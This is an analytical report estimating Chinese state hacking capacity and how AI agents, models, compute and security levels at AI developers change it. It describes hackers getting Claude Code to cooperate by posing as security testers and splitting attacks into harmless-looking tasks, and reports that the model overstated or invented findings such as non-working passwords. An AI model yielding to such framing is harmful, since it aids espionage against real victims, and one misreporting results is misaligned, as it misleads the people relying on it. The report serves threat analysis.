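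### What is known about Chinese targeting

Public evidence of Chinese state hackers attacking AI developers is thin. No leading American developer appears to have confirmed that they stole its weights.

The clearest attempt was against OpenAI, which reported in October 2024 that a suspected China-based group it called SweetSpecter had sent phishing emails to its employees. The attempt failed. It suggests that somebody in China was interested in OpenAI's staff, but one or two people can run a phishing campaign, so it is not evidence of an OC4 operation.

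*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a later campaign against people around the companies. Proofpoint, a security firm, said that a China-aligned group had posed as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts. The hackers may have been more interested in future American rules on AI and chip exports than in the models. Counting this campaign as an attack on Anthropic would exaggerate the effort against developers, though stolen contacts and correspondence could help with a later attack on the company.

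The largest documented effort to copy American models comes from Chinese companies. They use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

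The three agencies think the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is much weaker than saying that the government directed them. The companies' staff are AI developers who break American companies' terms of use, so counting them as state hackers would be a mistake. It is also hard to estimate how many people were involved from millions of automated requests. Distillation may reduce the need for hackers, since it gives Chinese companies some of a model's abilities without its weights.

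Evidence about insiders is also hard to attribute. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in a filing before its stock market listing in November 2026, wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It did not link them to China, and North Korea is well known for placing workers in foreign companies this way. A single employee may be able to take a great deal without any team of hackers. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. They later alleged that Ding copied more than 1,000 files and intended to benefit the Chinese government, among others.

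Advanced models have already leaked through accidental or unauthorised releases. RAND cites one or perhaps two irreversible leaks of leading models, referring to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. There is no public evidence that state hackers caused either leak.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that China has not tried hard. An AI developer might not notice an intrusion, as Volt Typhoon's victims did not for years, or might have reasons to keep quiet about it. But there is also no public evidence that a team of 100 or 1,000 people exists, and the companies' vulnerability does not prove that one does.

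### What the companies say they can withstand

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't reliably stop the best state hackers. According to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic designed its security to protect model weights against "most non-state attackers", such as criminals and corporate spies. That scope excluded states using capabilities such as new combinations of zero-days, and "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined by their access to systems that process weights. Defending against them would require further investment.

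According to ai.rud.is, the August report kept these limits and added that no frontier developer met the higher standard. Anthropic knows its own systems well but has less information about its competitors' systems, so its statement about the whole industry deserves less weight.

Outside assessments reach a similar conclusion. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. A company at level 3 should be able to stop most crime syndicates but not a standard operation by a leading state. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at level 3.

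Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report, according to Faisal. An outside assessment could easily miss controls that a company keeps secret. But Anthropic's own reports also exclude the most capable state attackers, so the dispute is mainly about whether Anthropic has fully reached level 3, which matters less for a comparison with China.

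If the assessments are right, an OC4 operation would have a good chance against either company, and China would need to commit only about 0.5 percent of the middle estimate of its total. If a developer raised its security to level 4, China would have to plan for an operation closer to OC5, with ten times as many people and up to a hundred times as much money. A few extra defences could therefore protect a developer more than any plausible reduction in the number of Chinese hackers.

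Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to RAND's level 4 across the industry once AI can automate most AI research or replace leading weapons specialists. The company says any commitment to follow that recommendation would have to depend on what its competitors do, but it promises to research unconventional ways of stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. Rosen thinks companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures would slow their work, which gives each developer a reason to wait for the others to adopt them first.

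## How AI changes what a headcount measures

AI now does much of the work in some Chinese intrusions, so a hacking force can attack more networks without hiring anyone. If AI does 80 to 90 percent of the labour, each operator can produce at most five to ten times as much. The real gain is probably smaller, because people still have to choose targets, check results and use what they steal. Access to capable models, computing power and money is a better guide to capacity than it once was, but outsiders find it about as hard to measure as staff numbers.

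### The 2025 campaign against 30 targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. To make the model cooperate, they claimed to work for security firms testing defences and split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

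People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning to attack and the choice of which data to copy. In between, Claude looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, moved through networks and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

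The hackers' requests to Claude gave Anthropic unusually direct evidence of how a state group works. Anthropic based its percentages on the pace and volume of those requests, but it did not publish the calculation or estimate how many people took part. It also could not see work the hackers did without Claude. They seem to have passed their access to other teams afterwards, and the percentages probably leave out those teams' work.

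### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

ARTEX is a free program that a Chinese engineer released in July 2026 as a tool for defenders. It has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike compared the model to a car's engine and programs like ARTEX to the body and wheels. A user enters a target, and AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) search it for known flaws and try to exploit them.

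The best-documented Chinese case involves Vapor Panda, an espionage group that CrowdStrike tracks. From 17 October 2026, the group used ARTEX, an AI-powered tool, against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers were active inside nine of them, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). CrowdStrike wrote that such tools allow "a small team" to pursue more targets than it could manually, but did not estimate the team's size. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the hackers ran the campaign from a single ARTEX controller over 11 days, and that a person gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

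Zorz also describes a smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, which Kaspersky investigated. Chinese-speaking hackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then waited two weeks. They then installed software that received its commands from an AI model. It took two minutes to secure its position and five hours to map the network. A few days later it spread to other machines, copied passwords and exported a database in under an hour. Gaining control of the administrator accounts took three to four days, but these active phases add up to about six hours. The software may have spent much of the remaining time waiting for a person.

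Palo Alto Networks reported that other Chinese-speaking hackers used a similar free program, Cairn, for 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September (Sabin, 2026, *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*). Their use of Chinese does not show that they worked for the state.

### How firmly officials blame China

In December 2026 The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible" for several intrusions into American government systems, including networks used by the CIA and the FBI (quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies*, 2026). Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that officials were quite confident such hackers had breached an unclassified system that American spy agencies use to analyse public information, but thought it only likely that they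 had also broken into the FBI's National Crime Information Center. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some officials and experts reached a similar judgement about the Agriculture Department.

These judgements come from anonymous officials, and outsiders can't check the evidence. The CIA declined to comment, and the FBI and the Agriculture Department did not answer the newspaper's questions. The New York Post called the use of ARTEX in all three attacks a major sign of Chinese involvement, but anyone could download the program until October, and copies still circulate. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes an attacker the firm could not identify.

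Even if the attribution is right, "tied to China" could mean MSS officers, contractors or freelancers. Officials thought AI had most likely helped the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession, but nobody has published how many people were involved. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies AI tools had affected.

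### The labour multiplier

Suppose AI does a share *p* of the labour in each intrusion. People do the rest, so the same staff can handle more intrusions, up to this limit:

*maximum output per operator = 1 ÷ (1 − p)*

| Share of labour done by AI | Human hours left out of 100 | Maximum output per operator |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 80% | 20 | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 95% | 5 | 20 times |
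| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

When AI's share of the work is high, a small error in estimating that share changes the limit a lot. If AI had done 95 percent of the work in the 2025 campaign instead of 90 percent, the limit would be twice as high.

The formula also applies only to the labour that the share measures, and Anthropic's 80 to 90 percent is a share of tactical work. Suppose tactical work is half the labour behind an operation, and AI doesn't help the managers, toolmakers and translators who do the other half. Then 90 percent of the tactical work is 45 percent of the total, and the limit falls from ten times to 1.8 times.

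Timings from the same campaign suggest a much higher gain. Anthropic reports that, in one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving it. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. If each hour of Claude's work replaced an hour of a person's, output per operator would rise 19 to 31 times. But these examples leave out the time people spent building the attack system and choosing targets. An hour of AI work may also replace much more or much less than an hour of human work.

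Speed is an even worse measure of labour saved. The Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews reports in *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI 'โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก'* (2026) that CrowdStrike found Vapor Panda's agents issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, over 37 times the human rate. But an agent can issue dozens of useless commands where an experienced operator would need only one.

### What lowers the multiplier

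An invented example shows how quickly the gain shrinks. Each row of the table adds to the one above it.

| Assumption | Human hours per successful intrusion | Gain over manual work |
|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 100 | None |
| AI does 90 percent | 10 | 10 times |
| Checking the AI's claims takes 5 hours | 15 | 6.7 times |
| Half as many attempts succeed | 30 | 3.3 times |
| Analysing the stolen data takes another 50 hours | 80, compared with 150 without AI | 1.9 times |

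Checking the agents' findings does take operators' time, as the false findings in the 2025 campaign show. The effect of failed attempts is harder to judge. The nine organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed activity are at most 4.5 percent of Vapor Panda's targets, but nobody knows what share the group would have entered by hand. If the agents give up without taking any of an operator's time, failures also matter little, and the fourth row is too pessimistic.

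Analysis could become the main limit if AI speeds up break-ins but people still read all the stolen data. That division of work seems unlikely to last, since Claude was already sorting stolen data by its intelligence value in 2025. If AI did 80 percent of the analysis in the example, the total would fall to 40 hours and the gain would rise to almost four times.

A force that automates its attacks can also lose some of its access. Constantin reports that Joe Lin, who runs an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, said attackers who move very fast are "trading off on stealth" and on depth. A state that wants to stay inside a telephone network for years may therefore use AI less than a criminal who wants to steal a database quickly.

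If AI made each person two to ten times as productive, the 20,000 people in the middle estimate of those working on intrusions could do the work of 40,000 to 200,000 without AI. This assumes that all of them use AI and that it helps equally with all their jobs. Neither is likely yet. CrowdStrike had never seen Vapor Panda use AI tools before October 2026. Uncertainty about the size of the gain also adds to the uncertainty in the headcount. The high estimate is about 15 times the low one, but if AI doubled the output of the low force and multiplied that of the high one by ten, the high force's output would be about 75 times as large.

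The same arithmetic applies to a single target. RAND compares a standard state operation to the work of 100 people. With a fivefold gain, 20 people could do that work.

### Models, computing power and money

The quality of the model a force can use may soon matter more than the number of its operators. In 2025 the Chinese hackers depended on an American company, which banned their accounts. A year later, Vapor Panda mostly used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, along with a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. American developers can't withdraw DeepSeek's models, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately.

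Open-weight AI models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months on hacking tasks, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). If that gap holds, a force with access to the best closed models is about half a year ahead of one that relies on free open-weight models. The gap between America and China may be similar, since Ferren and colleagues estimate that America leads in AI overall by a matter of months.

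Hackers can also get access to closed models indirectly. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes how DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as their own. One of those customers was probably affiliated with the PLA. So even an accurate list of the models a Chinese unit had bought might not show which ones it was using.

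Free models may already be good enough for many attacks. Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks told Sabin in November 2026 that the firm was seeing more active attacks than ever. He said open-weight models were approaching the abilities of the best closed ones, and hackers were doing serious damage by combining them with tools like ARTEX and Cairn. This supports counting access to models as part of hacking capacity, though a rise in detected attacks does not show how many people or states carried them out.

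Computing power is easier to quantify, at least for a single case. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. That would cost $420 at an assumed price of $0.30 per million tokens, or $4,200 at $3. The same money would pay one hacker for between two weeks and four months at i-Soon's wages of about $1,000 a month. AI is therefore not always much cheaper than a Chinese contractor's staff, but it is faster and the state does not have to recruit it.

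Even at the higher price, using that many tokens on each of 200 targets would cost only $840,000. The agents that carried out the plans would add to the cost, but most targets probably needed far less planning. A small criminal gang might be unable to afford this, but the Chinese state could. Computing power would be more of a constraint if China wanted thousands of agents to search all widely used software for flaws day and night.

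A hacker's spending and computing capacity don't measure how much AI they can use, because hackers also steal access to AI models. According to Sabin, Amazon found attackers using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models and then using those credentials to carry out more attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who used a victim's stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks.

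Outsiders can count the tools, but this has the same weakness as counting tracked groups. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. Ninety percent first appeared after the developer removed the program from GitHub. Some belong to researchers and security testers, and an attacker could hide a panel or run several. Vapor Panda used only one controller for more than 200 targets.

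### Finding flaws with AI

AI could also reduce China's dependence on a small number of expert flaw-finders. Two undergraduates at a Chinese university used Claude to look for flaws around the clock, according to CyberScoop. One of their automated searches of network device software produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Google attributed at least ten zero-days to Chinese espionage groups combined in 2025. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Google counted flaws that hackers had used, while some of the students' findings may be false or useless. Still, two students could not have searched at that rate by hand, and Chinese reporting rules could bring such discoveries to the state.

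Nikita Shah's commentary for CSIS includes a much larger claim, citing unattributed "suggestions" that China may have built an equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model several years earlier. Mythos Preview is very good at finding software flaws. The Chinese system was supposedly more scalable and autonomous, which Shah takes to imply that China's tools for finding flaws could be years ahead of America's.

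The source of this claim is unclear. Shah does not name the people who made the suggestion or the organisation that built the system, and gives no example of a flaw it found. Repeating the claim in a think-tank commentary adds no evidence for it.

A weaker version of the claim is plausible. A Chinese laboratory may well have had an excellent system that automated parts of the search for software flaws, and somebody may later have compared it to Mythos. Programmers had built such systems long before modern AI, for instance by feeding programs random input until they crashed. But a system that matched Mythos several years ago would have needed an AI model far ahead of any public model at the time.

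Chinese behaviour since then gives little support to the stronger claim. Google's counts of Chinese zero-days show no surge since 2023. The head of the MSS also presented Mythos as a disruptive advance, which would be an odd reaction if China had had something better for years. A secret system could still exist, since its users might save its discoveries for important targets and the minister might have reasons to hide it. But the claim comes with no source or example, so it should not change an estimate of China's capacity.

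### Small attackers and large ones

AI may reduce China's advantage in numbers by giving everybody the same help. Anthropic concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between states and individuals. Its cases include a lone hacktivist using stolen keys to AI services, and criminals who took more than 2,100 access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Both ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic warned that it had chosen its most notable cases, so a typical small attacker can probably do less.

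If AI raises every force's productivity equally, the ratio between them stays the same. After a fivefold gain, hacking forces of 20,000 and 1,000 people would do the work of 100,000 and 5,000, which is still twenty to one. But extra capacity is useful only while there are targets left. Suppose 10,000 poorly defended networks are worth entering, and one operator can handle ten a year by hand. Covering them all in a year takes 1,000 operators without AI and 100 after a tenfold gain. The smaller force could then cover them all with 100 of its people, and the larger force's additional operators would add nothing against these targets.

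Large forces keep other advantages, especially the data they have already stolen. When Vapor Panda attacked a Greek government body, the operator gave the AI agent a 2022 file containing the organisation's authentication keys, according to Zorz. The agent used them to read mailboxes, then entered the internal network using another key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak. A newcomer with the same model would not have had these keys. China has spent two decades collecting such material, and AI makes it easier to search.

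China also has more uses for stolen data. Its police and intelligence bureaus each have their own surveillance targets, and a shortage of staff to read stolen mail used to limit how many they could follow. Dakota Cary told The New York Times that Chinese hackers are "often some of the first" to adopt a better tool. AI will therefore probably narrow China's lead in breaking into weak networks but widen its lead in surveillance and in using stolen data.

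The skills that a force needs may also change. Anthropic concluded from 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they orchestrated AI systems rather than for technical skill. Counts of people with hacking qualifications could leave out some people who are dangerous in this way.

### Gains for defenders

Defenders can use AI too, and they have some advantages against automated attacks. AI attack tools mostly exploit known flaws in familiar ways. ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) summarises the agency's view that the tools let attackers work faster, hit more victims and try more routes, but don't change the techniques. Meyers told ABC News that defenders therefore already know how to protect themselves. Google's John Hultquist told Sabin that automated attacks are also easier to notice because they produce a lot of suspicious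 activity. The tools can have security flaws themselves, as researchers found with ARTEX (Jungco, *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked*, 2026).

Noticing an attack helps only if somebody can react in time. The FBI has seen ARTEX users get from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Hultquist said that incident-response companies were stretched to capacity and that some were turning victims away. Some attackers are also automating ways to avoid detection. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage had agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it.

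AI can find and fix flaws before attackers use them, and Ferren and colleagues think it could make software safer on a large scale. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it. Rich technology companies will probably benefit sooner than small water utilities, so Chinese hackers could find it harder to enter the best-defended networks but easier to enter the worst-defended ones.

Comparisons of Chinese and FBI staff numbers now depend on how well each side uses AI. Wray's ratio implies about 50,000 Chinese hackers for 1,000 FBI agents and analysts. If AI made the hackers five times as productive and did nothing for the FBI, the effective ratio would be 250 to one. If it made both five times as productive, the ratio would still be fifty to one, but the FBI would have five times as many intrusions to investigate.
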